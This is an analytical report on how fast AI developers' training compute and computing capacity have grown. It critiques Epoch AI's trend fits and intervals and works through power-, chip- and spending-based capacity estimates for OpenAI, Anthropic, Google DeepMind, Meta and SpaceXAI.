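When Epoch AI fitted only OpenAI's flagship GPT models, it found growth of 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The fit used five data points, and Epoch AI called the trend "incredibly noisy" and considered OpenAI's full set of models more representative. The five were presumably GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fitting those models with the figures in Epoch AI's later table gives 11.8x a year.

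The estimate is high mainly because GPT-1 used so little compute. Without it, a fit to the other four models gives 6.8x. Growth also slowed, because each numbered generation took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before (106, 163 and 68 times) while the gaps between releases lengthened from 8 months to 15 and then 34. The annual rate fell from more than 700x between GPT-1 and GPT-2 to 53x between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 4.5x between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A single straight line averages these rates, and Epoch AI noted that a slowing trend would fit better.

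Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. That would have been growth of 5.0x a year from GPT-4, well below the fitted 10.9x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, like Epoch AI, considers it likely that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. Because no figure for GPT-5 has been published, a line fitted to the OpenAI models with known compute misses this likely decline.

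The bootstrap interval for these five models is also unreliable, because its ends depend on which pairs of models happen to be drawn together. When five models are drawn with replacement, only 4% of samples contain all five, and 58% contain three or fewer. About 10% contain just two, so the fitted line passes through both. The slope is 2.3x a year if those two are GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but more than 1,200x a year if they are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released less than four months apart.

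The usual alternative is to calculate the standard error from the scatter around the line and multiply it by a value from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for how poorly a few points determine the scatter. The multiplier is 2.35 for five points, compared with 1.645 for a large sample. For the same models, this gives an interval of 3.6x to 38x. The method assumes independent, normally distributed errors around a straight line, which doesn't fit these models well because their growth slowed so clearly.

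### Top models or all models

Defensible estimates of a single company's growth rate vary widely. The fits below all use OpenAI models from Epoch AI's table of notable models, with intervals calculated from the *t* distribution.

| Models included | Number | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, August 2017 to August 2025 | 22 | 4.6x | 3.2x–6.8x |
| All, August 2017 to May 2024 | 18 | 6.2x | 3.8x–10x |
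| All, 2020 to August 2025 | 16 | 3.8x | 2.0x–7.3x |
| Every new record since August 2017 | 11 | 5.3x | 4.1x–6.9x |
| Records since 2020 that beat the last by at least a tenth | 5 | 3.8x | 2.3x–6.3x |
| GPT-1 to GPT-4, including GPT-3.5 | 5 | 12x | 3.6x–38x |

The second row covers the same period as Epoch AI's 2024 fit but gives 6.2x instead of 5.3x, probably because Epoch AI has since revised its database. Leaving out the years before 2020 lowers the growth rate for all OpenAI models from 4.6x to 3.8x.

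Epoch AI's selection rule includes a model if it ranked among its developer's ten largest when it came out, so a developer's first ten models always qualify. The rule has little effect on OpenAI, which has few models. All 22 qualified, including the speech recogniser Whisper, which ranked tenth. For a developer with many releases, such as Google, the rule keeps small early models but drops small later ones, which makes the fitted line steeper.

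Fitting only a developer's largest models always raises the level of the trend line. Since 2020, training compute has grown 3.8x a year both for OpenAI's five substantial records and for its full set of 16 models, but in mid-2023 the line through the records was 11 times higher than the line through all 16. Estimating when a company will cross a regulatory threshold requires the line for its largest models.

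The effect on the slope depends on how the company's range of models changes. Suppose the log compute of a company's models in any year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, roughly the scatter among all OpenAI models. On average, the largest of two models is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of ten is 1.54 above. If the company goes from two releases a year to ten over five years while the training compute of its typical model grows 4x a year, the compute of its largest model will grow about 6.3x a year.

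Using only records also understates the scatter in the data, because each record must be larger than the last. The interval for OpenAI's 11 records is narrower than the one for all 22 models. An overestimate for one model can also exclude later models that were actually larger. A line that ends on a record also leaves out the time since then. OpenAI's largest run grew 3.9x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, the largest run grew by an average of only 3.5x a year between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-5.

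Medians over all models can be even more erratic, because they depend on which small models happen to be in the sample. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold between 2023 and 2024 but only 1.35-fold between 2024 and 2025. Neither figure is much help in estimating how fast any company was scaling up its largest runs.

The number of top models included makes little difference to the estimated growth rate for the field as a whole. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. In a separate analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch AI found no significant differences between the top 5, 10 and 15, and similar results for start dates from 2017 to 2019. These tests used models from many developers, so they don't show that a fit to one developer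 is equally robust.

### Merged organisations and outliers

Google Brain and DeepMind were separate groups within Google until they merged in April 2023. Epoch AI treats them as one developer throughout and also includes models from Google Research and Google. The alternative is to treat Google DeepMind as a continuation of DeepMind alone. DeepMind's largest model before the merger was Gopher, from December 2021, and training compute grew 9.0x a year from Gopher to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But Google Research had trained a larger model, PaLM, by April 2022, and compute grew 6.0x a year from PaLM to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The merger therefore accounts for part of DeepMind's apparent acceleration.

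Over the longer period since October 2015, the estimated growth rate is nearly the same for DeepMind alone (3.6x a year) as for the combined groups (3.5x). But extending DeepMind's fit back to 2013 to include DQN, a small system that learned to play Atari games, raises its rate to 6.6x.

Epoch AI excluded two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because including them raised the starting point of the trend and lowered growth at the frontier after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Most of their training compute went into simulating games, and Epoch AI's estimates for them at the time were far above the trend. Its later table lists them at only 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute of GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, so they are no longer high outliers. An extreme value may be a bad estimate, and analysts should check it before deciding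 whether the model belongs in the trend.

Low outliers can also affect the fitted growth rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits twelve frontier models from 2012 to 2026 and gets 3.5x a year, but warns that the slope is "fragile to point selection". Excluding one small model, Google's BERT-Large, raises it towards an earlier published estimate of 4.2x.

### Testing for a change in trend

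A developer's growth can speed up or slow down, so Epoch AI compared the single line with lines that change slope at some date, with or without a jump. One criterion was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat L$$

where *k* is the number of parameters the model fits, *n* the number of data points and *L̂* the probability of the data under the best fit. Lower is better, and the first term penalises complexity. The other criterion was ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the line to nine tenths of the data, predicts the remaining tenth and repeats this until every part has been left out once. For Google DeepMind the two disagreed:

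| Trend | BIC | Mean squared prediction error | Latest growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 186 | 1.37 | 4.9x |
| Change of slope | 160 | 1.42 | 3.5x |
| Jump and change of slope | 153 | 1.50 | 5.2x |

Epoch AI kept the single line because adding the jump made the predictions slightly worse. It did so despite a BIC difference of 34 in favour of the jump, which would normally be overwhelming evidence, equivalent to odds of about 20 million to one.

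One likely reason for the conflict is that the BIC doesn't fully account for the search over possible break dates. The more dates an analyst tries, the better the best-fitting date will look by chance. The BIC also assumes independent errors, so a run of models that all lie above the line can look like strong evidence of a break. But the cross-validation result is weak evidence for the single line. An error of 1.37 means that predictions were typically off by a factor of about 15, and the differences between the three fits are small compared with their uncertainty. Cross-validation also usually leaves out models at random, so it tests how well a line fills gaps between known models, which is easier than forecasting beyond the last one.

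One of the two models with a break implies that Google DeepMind's growth slowed to 3.5x a year after January 2018, while the other implies that its compute jumped and then grew 5.2x a year. Epoch AI concluded that whether the trend sped up or slowed down depended on modelling details.

Tests for a break in the trend are unstable when the segments are short. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a break, but when it resampled the data for all notable models, the upper limit for recent growth still reached a factor of 160 million per year. For OpenAI's 22 models, the same requirement would allow a break only between May 2021 and April 2022, so the test couldn't detect a slowdown in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic and xAI have four models each, which is too few to test.

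### More recent estimates

The May 2024 figures predate Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The table below extends them with Epoch AI's data up to September 2025. For each developer, it includes every language model since 2020 that was at least 10% larger than the developer's previous largest. The intervals again use the *t* distribution.

| Developer | Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
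|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | May 2020 to February 2025 | 3.8x | 2.3x–6.3x |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | January 2020 to December 2023 | 4.2x | 2.8x–6.5x |
| Meta | 7 | August 2021 to April 2025 | 7.5x | 4.6x–12x |
| Anthropic | 4 | July 2023 to February 2025 | 3.8x | 1.2x–11x |
| xAI | 4 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 26x | 8.4x–82x |
| Alibaba | 7 | March 2021 to September 2025 | 5.2x | 3.9x–6.9x |

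xAI is the only developer whose interval lies entirely above 5x a year. It started with a small model in 2023 and caught up with the frontier within about 15 months, so its 26x mostly measures the catching up. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, growth was 2.5x a year. Meta's rate depends heavily on where the line starts. Its Llama models alone give 11x, but adding one earlier model, OPT-175B from 2022, lowers the rate to 6.9x. Google DeepMind's line ends with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so it contains no information about the company's growth since 2023.

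Anthropic's interval is probably too narrow. Its models scatter around the fitted line by only 0.19 orders of magnitude, less than the error Epoch AI expects in even its Confident estimates. If the estimates deserve only the Likely grade, the interval runs from about 0.5x to 27x. METR, an AI safety research organisation, had access to internal information for its November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is evidence that Anthropic's compute growth has not recently sped up, but it doesn't give the growth rate.

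Trend estimates have mostly grouped Chinese developers together. With data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest language models from China had grown 2.9x a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x elsewhere. Choosing the break in trend by BIC alone would have raised the Chinese figure to 3.5x. Alibaba's rate of 5.2x is higher than all three, but it includes two small models from early 2021. From Qwen-72B in November 2023 onwards, its rate is 4.0x, with an interval of 2.0x to 7.8x. DeepSeek's four models in the table span only seven months and give a rate of 6.8x a year, but even with Confident estimates the interval would run from 0.7x to 69x.

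*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates OpenAI's total research and development compute from 2018 to 2025, which includes experiments as well as training, by converting spending data from tax filings and Epoch AI into FLOP. The estimates lie close to a straight line on a log scale. The slope nearly matches the growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, which has doubled about every seven months, so OpenAI's R&D compute grew roughly 3.3x a year. The conversion involves guesses about chips, prices and utilisation, but the spending records cover every year, including those in which OpenAI published nothing about the compute behind its models.

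## What do power, chip and spending records show about the five largest US developers?

Analysts can also estimate a developer's growth from the power its chips draw, the chips its parent company buys and the money it spends on computing. These records continue through 2025 and 2026, when developers published little about individual models. They measure a developer's compute capacity rather than the size of its training runs.

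On September 3, 2026, Epoch AI published capacity estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI. It lists no revisions since then. For each estimate, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model, which gives every uncertain input a probability distribution and draws values for all of them at random many times. Epoch AI reports the median result with a 90% interval.

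| Developer | Main evidence | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company's own power figures | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5x |
| Anthropic | Spending for 2024, power for 2025 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7x |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, times a judged share | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8x |
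| Meta | Meta's chips, times a judged share | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | Chips in known data centres | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) | 3.1x |

The medians add up to 1.46 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.15 million a year later, a 4.2-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power about tripled over the same year.

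### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. These are year-end figures, and the one for 2025 was still an estimate, judging by the labels on OpenAI's chart, which Epoch AI reproduced. The chart is labeled "ending GW" and its last bar "2025E", while the text doesn't specify the date within each year.

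OpenAI also didn't specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. IT power is what the chips, servers and networking equipment draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power. The table follows Epoch AI's calculation for the end of 2025.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
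| Power according to OpenAI | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Correction for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Correction in case the figure is facility power | 0.99x | 0.73x–1.05x |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 1.04x | 0.90x–1.20x |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441–2,291 MW |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use | 1.0 quarter | 0.5–2.0 quarters |
| IT equipment other than servers | 1.14x | 1.00x–1.35x |
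| Capacity | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million H100e |

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that nearly all of OpenAI's chips came from Nvidia, that OpenAI keeps them for several years, and that the chips it adds each year match the mix Nvidia was selling a short time earlier, to allow for installation. An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of server power, or 1,453 watts with the other IT equipment, so one megawatt runs 688 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e, 1.8 times as much as a megawatt of H100s. If installation took longer than Epoch AI assumes, fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells, and its computing capacity was lower than estimated.

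Because of these hardware improvements, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power consumption. Dividing Epoch AI's median estimates of computing power by OpenAI's figures for power consumption gives 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023, 640 at the end of 2024 and 917 at the end of 2025. In 2025, power consumption grew 3.2x and computing power per megawatt grew 1.4x, so total computing power grew 4.5x.

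Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided that by the rental price of computing at the time. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), 6% below the one based on power.

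The two methods agree less closely on growth. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), a third more than the power method, so it implies that capacity grew 3.2x in 2025 instead of 4.5x. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI published them for specific dates, whereas the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals. The intervals overlap enough that the two capacity estimates are compatible, but the growth rate is less certain than the close match for 2025 suggests.

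The check is not fully independent either. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it read OpenAI's figures as IT power partly because that reading better matched the spending estimate. Reading them as facility power would reduce the 2025 estimate to just over 1 million H100e.

Nvidia's accounts provide a weaker check. The company reported that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI usually describes itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and 1.74 million would be at most 13% of that total. This share is consistent with Nvidia's statement, but a considerably higher or lower one would be too.

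### Rounding in OpenAI's power series

OpenAI gave its power figures to one decimal place, so a published value of 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Rounding could therefore shift that value by up to 25%, but the value of 1.9 GW by less than 3%. The table shows how much the growth in power could vary because of rounding alone.

| Period | From the published figures | Slowest possible | Fastest possible |
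|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0x | 2.2x (0.25 to 0.55 GW) | 4.3x (0.15 to 0.65 GW) |
| 2025 | 3.2x | 2.8x (0.65 to 1.85 GW) | 3.5x (0.55 to 1.95 GW) |
| Both years, average per year | 3.1x | 2.7x (0.25 to 1.85 GW) | 3.6x (0.15 to 1.95 GW) |

The two-year average is more precise than the figure for 2024 because it doesn't depend on the middle value and spreads the error in the starting value over two years. An error in the middle value moves the two annual rates in opposite directions. If the true values were 0.15, 0.65 and 1.85 GW, growth slowed from 4.3x to 2.8x. If they were 0.25, 0.55 and 1.95 GW, it sped up from 2.2x to 3.5x. We therefore can't tell from this series whether OpenAI's growth was accelerating.

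The unrounded figures can't be recovered from OpenAI's chart, because Epoch AI measured the bars and found that their heights match the rounded labels. Friar's statement that compute grew 9.5x over two years adds no precision, since 9.5 is exactly 1.9 divided by 0.2, the two rounded figures. Given the rounding, the true factor could be anywhere from 7.4 to 13.

Epoch AI's model may slightly understate this problem. It treats large rounding errors as less likely than small ones, but rounding to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt makes all errors up to 50 MW about equally likely. If they were equally likely, the 90% interval for the rounding error would be ±45 MW instead of ±34 MW. An error of 45 MW is negligible next to 1,900 MW but is 23% of the 2023 figure.

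### Anthropic: a different method for each year

For 2024, Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic and relies on press reports that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion in 2025. To estimate capacity on December 31, 2024, it needs the rate of spending on that day. If spending grows exponentially through 2025, the rate at the start of the year is

$$R = S\,\frac{k}{e^{k}-1}$$

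where *S* is the total for 2025 and *k* the natural logarithm of the growth factor over the year. Spending grew 2.7x between the two annual totals, so *k* is about 1.0 and *R* about $4.0 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks growth was probably faster later in the period. Its median assumption raises *k* to 1.16, which lowers *R* to about $3.6 billion.

Epoch AI then divides this spending by the price of computing. Renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed long contracts and used cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. At the median of $1.95 an hour, $3.58 billion pays for 209,000 H100e rented for all 8,760 hours of the year.

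For 2025, Epoch AI starts from the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo to investors, which taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, and allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for 52% of the power (35% to 70%), at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia's and Google's chips accounted for the rest, at 977 H100e per megawatt. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e at the median power of 1,377 MW. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

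Physical evidence supports part of this total. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100e, were running at the end of 2025 on an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Amazon has another 200,000 H100e in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic. The Indiana campus alone had more than twice Anthropic's estimated capacity of a year earlier, so the company's computing capacity almost certainly grew very fast.

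Anthropic's growth factor of 5.7x is still uncertain because it compares a spending estimate for 2024 with a power estimate for 2025. For OpenAI, the spending method gave a higher figure than the power method at the end of 2024, so combining the methods in the same way would give growth of 3.4x instead of 4.5x. If the spending method overstates Anthropic's 2024 capacity by the same proportion, Anthropic's growth was about 7.5x.

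The spending and power figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI that year but, according to the memo, ended it with 74% as much power. Anthropic's 2025 spending of $6.8 billion matched OpenAI's in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic ended 2025 with three times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips were cheaper or less power-efficient, or that the accounting differed.

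Newer figures support a rise in spending late in 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share listing, is dated October 26, after Epoch AI built its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expenses were $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If the total for 2025 was $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much as in the first. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which cites Fortune, gives a figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first.

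From these numbers, Anthropic appears to have been spending between $9 billion and $13 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $11 billion a year and $1.30 per H100e-hour, a typical price for long contracts in 2025, it would have had about 970,000 H100e, 4.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024. This is only a rough check, because the expenses in the prospectus include data centre costs, equipment leases and energy bills as well as cloud rental, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

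### Google DeepMind and Meta: a share of the parent company's chips

Google and Meta own far more AI chips than their AI labs use. Google rents many to outside customers, including Anthropic, and both companies use others for recommender systems, which choose the advertisements and posts that people see. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips the parent company owns and multiplies that number by the share it believes the lab receives.

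The evidence on the number of chips is fairly good. In its AI Chip Owners explorer, Epoch AI estimates chip numbers mainly from the chip revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) report, then uses company statements and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among buyers. The sellers record revenue on delivery, sometimes to a firm that only assembles servers, so Epoch AI deducts chips that are not yet running. It assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has reported an installation time of about three months, later shortened to weeks.

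Applying one delay to every chip can undercount the chips in use. Suppose a company's stock of chips triples every year, and two thirds of its new chips wait a year for installation while the rest start work immediately. At any time, 56% of the chips it has bought are running. An analyst who applied the typical delay of one year to every chip would count only 33%. This error has little effect on estimated growth if the delays stay the same, but early 2025 was unusual because overheating held up many GB200 installations for months.

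For Google, Epoch AI estimates 4.98 million H100e owned at the end of 2025 and 3.42 million in operation. It then calculates DeepMind's share as

$$s = c\,s_{\text{cloud}} + (1-c)\,s_{\text{internal}}$$

where *c* is the fraction of Google's AI computing power that goes to its cloud business, *s*<sub>cloud</sub> is DeepMind's share of that part and *s*<sub>internal</sub> its share of the rest. DeepMind gets some of the cloud part because it includes running Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. Google's chief financial officer has said that *c* is about half. Epoch AI sets DeepMind's shares at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which gives 46% overall (32% to 67%) and a capacity of 1.58 million H100e.

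Epoch AI has only indirect evidence for the two shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion on R&D. This suggests that DeepMind uses about as much computing power for research as OpenAI does, but Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the money went to computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40% of Google's capacity. If the cloud business uses half, only a tenth would be left for search, advertising, YouTube and the consumer version of Gemini, which seems too little.

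For 2024, Google did not disclose DeepMind's share of its compute. Epoch AI used a range of 25% to 76% and called its choice "a fairly unprincipled guess". Applying the median of 44% to the 960,000 H100e in operation gives about 420,000 H100e for DeepMind.

The calculation for Meta is similar. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 1.72 million were running, and assigns 52% of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs (33% to 81%). It adds 91,000 H100e of rented capacity, but gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rental contracts had started by then. The evidence on the lab's share is thin. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that includes non-AI spending. Analysts on a podcast put the recommender systems' share of Meta's chips at 50% to 60%, and SemiAnalysis attributed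 about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 to the AI lab.

The one firm piece of evidence for 2024 is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built late that year to train frontier models. It made up roughly 15% of Meta's AI computing power, so the lab's share was probably at least 20%. Epoch AI's median estimate for that share is 45%.

Much of Meta's estimated growth comes from Epoch AI's assumptions. The chips Meta owned grew 2.8x in 2025. Assumptions about installation raise the growth of its working fleet to 3.1x, and the assumed increase in the lab's share, together with rented chips, raises the growth of the lab's capacity to 4.0x. DeepMind's estimated growth of 3.8x is close to the 3.6x growth of Google's working fleet because Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's share of the fleet was almost the same in both years. DeepMind's capacity would have grown 5.3x if that share rose from a third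 to a half, but only 2.4x if it fell from 60% to 40%.

### SpaceXAI: adding up data centres

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise of the five because most of the company's chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and it has published how many there are. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s running from September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a second batch of 100,000 was complete by February 2025, and that about two thirds of it was running at the end of 2024. Adding 34,000 H100e for other sites and rented chips gives a total of 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024.

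A year later, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and the first part of Colossus 2 had another 278,000, for a total of 554,000. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second part was already running, and adds about 61,000 H100e for other sites and rented chips. With these included, its median estimate is 635,000. Epoch AI's announcement of the estimates gives 615,000, which would make growth 3.0x instead of 3.1x. The lower number equals 554,000 plus 61,000, so it may leave out the second part of Colossus 2.

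The Colossus sites can also be used to check the conversion from power to chips. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of computing capacity at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the second part of Colossus 2 was online by April, which brings the two sites to about 832,000 H100e, or 832 H100e per megawatt. The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2025 give 865 and 917 H100e per megawatt, so the conversion seems about right.

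### How uncertain the growth factors are

Epoch AI gives intervals for each year's capacity but not for growth. The growth intervals in the table are calculated from the yearly ones, assuming that the errors in the two years are independent and normally distributed on a log scale. The table also separates inputs backed by records from those based on judgement.

| Developer | Growth in 2025 | 90% interval | Recorded or reported | Judged |
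|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5x | 3.0x–6.7x | Power in both years | Type of power, mix of chips |
| Anthropic | 5.7x | 3.4x–9.5x | Annual spending, one large campus | Total power, price of computing, mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8x | 1.7x–8.3x | Chip sales, size of the cloud business | DeepMind's share in both years |
| Meta | 4.0x | 1.7x–9.3x | Chip sales | Lab's share in both years, rented chips |
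| SpaceXAI | 3.1x | 2.5x–3.9x | Number of chips at each site | Chips running at year-end, rented chips |

For Google DeepMind and Meta, roughly two thirds of the variance in each year's estimate, on a log scale, comes from judgments about the share of the company's compute allocated to its lab. Epoch AI (2026) says that choosing the ranges for these shares involved "some guesswork", so the intervals partly reflect Epoch AI's uncertainty. A single statement from Google or Meta about its lab's allocation could narrow the intervals a lot, while more data on chip sales would narrow them only slightly.

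The intervals are probably too wide where the same error affects both years. If OpenAI's figures are really for facility power, both of its estimates are too high by a similar factor, so the growth rate barely changes. If rounding were the only source of error and computing power per megawatt were fixed at its estimated values, OpenAI's growth in 2025 would be between 4.1x and 5.1x. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic's interval, because Epoch AI used a different method for each year.

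No developer clearly grew faster than another. The largest difference, between Anthropic and SpaceXAI, is 1.8 standard errors, and a gap that size could appear by chance among the ten possible pairs of developers. A pooled model can use all five growth factors, but each covers only one year.

### Models that cloud companies serve

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google instead of buying access from the developer. It's debatable whether the chips that serve these customers count as the developer's capacity. The developer earns money from these chips but may not be able to move them to research.

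Epoch AI follows each company's accounting. Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI includes these chips in Anthropic's estimate. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and didn't pay for the computing, so Epoch AI excludes the chips from OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI has received none of that revenue since it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026.

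Estimates of how much computing power cloud partners use to run developers' models are uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI treated 25% of OpenAI's own capacity as typical for the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and 50% as the upper limit. In September, it gave 25% as a high estimate. For Anthropic, it started from a report that the company paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue. If that was 20% to 40% of what customers paid, sales through these partners were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, near the bottom of the range, and concludes that serving these customers took roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power.

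Counting Microsoft's part in OpenAI's total affects comparisons between the companies more than it affects growth. By Epoch AI's accounting, Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but 55% if OpenAI's total includes another 25% for Microsoft. OpenAI's growth factor would change only if Microsoft's part had grown at a different rate from OpenAI's own capacity. For example, if Microsoft's part rose from 10% to 25% of OpenAI's own capacity during 2025, growth including Microsoft would be 5.1x instead of 4.5x.

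### Evidence on growth in 2026

The records for 2026 include spending plans and contracts but no estimates of year-end capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). This is 3.1 times its cloud spending in 2025, compared with growth of 2.4x the year before. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, since newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

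Forecasts of power also point to fast growth. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. That would be 2.6x to 3.2x OpenAI's level a year earlier and 3.6x to 4.3x Anthropic's, before any improvement in the chips. In its memo, as taekim reported, OpenAI predicted only 3 to 4 GW for Anthropic, which would be growth of 2.1x to 2.9x. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI told the same investors that its own capacity would reach a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts within a year, while Epoch AI describes this as a forecast for 2027. If OpenAI had 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power would have grown 2.5x a year from 2025, more slowly than before.

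Contracts are a poor guide to current capacity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by April the company had secured more than the 10 GW of US capacity it had promised to secure by 2029. That is over five times what it was running at the end of 2025. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that, at the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

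Anthropic's actual expenses are better evidence. In the second quarter of 2026 they were four times as high as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). The prospectus doesn't give power in gigawatts or a breakdown by type of chip, as Tom's Hardware notes, so outsiders can't convert the expenses into H100e precisely. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus grew by another 200,000 in the first half of the year. These two additions alone would raise Anthropic's capacity from 1.19 million to about 1.67 million H100e by the middle of 2026, a 1.4-fold increase in six months.

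Higher rental prices make 2026 spending especially hard to convert into computing capacity. From October 2026, Google is due to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times the typical price of a long contract in 2025. Converting Google's payments at the 2025 price would therefore overestimate the capacity threefold.

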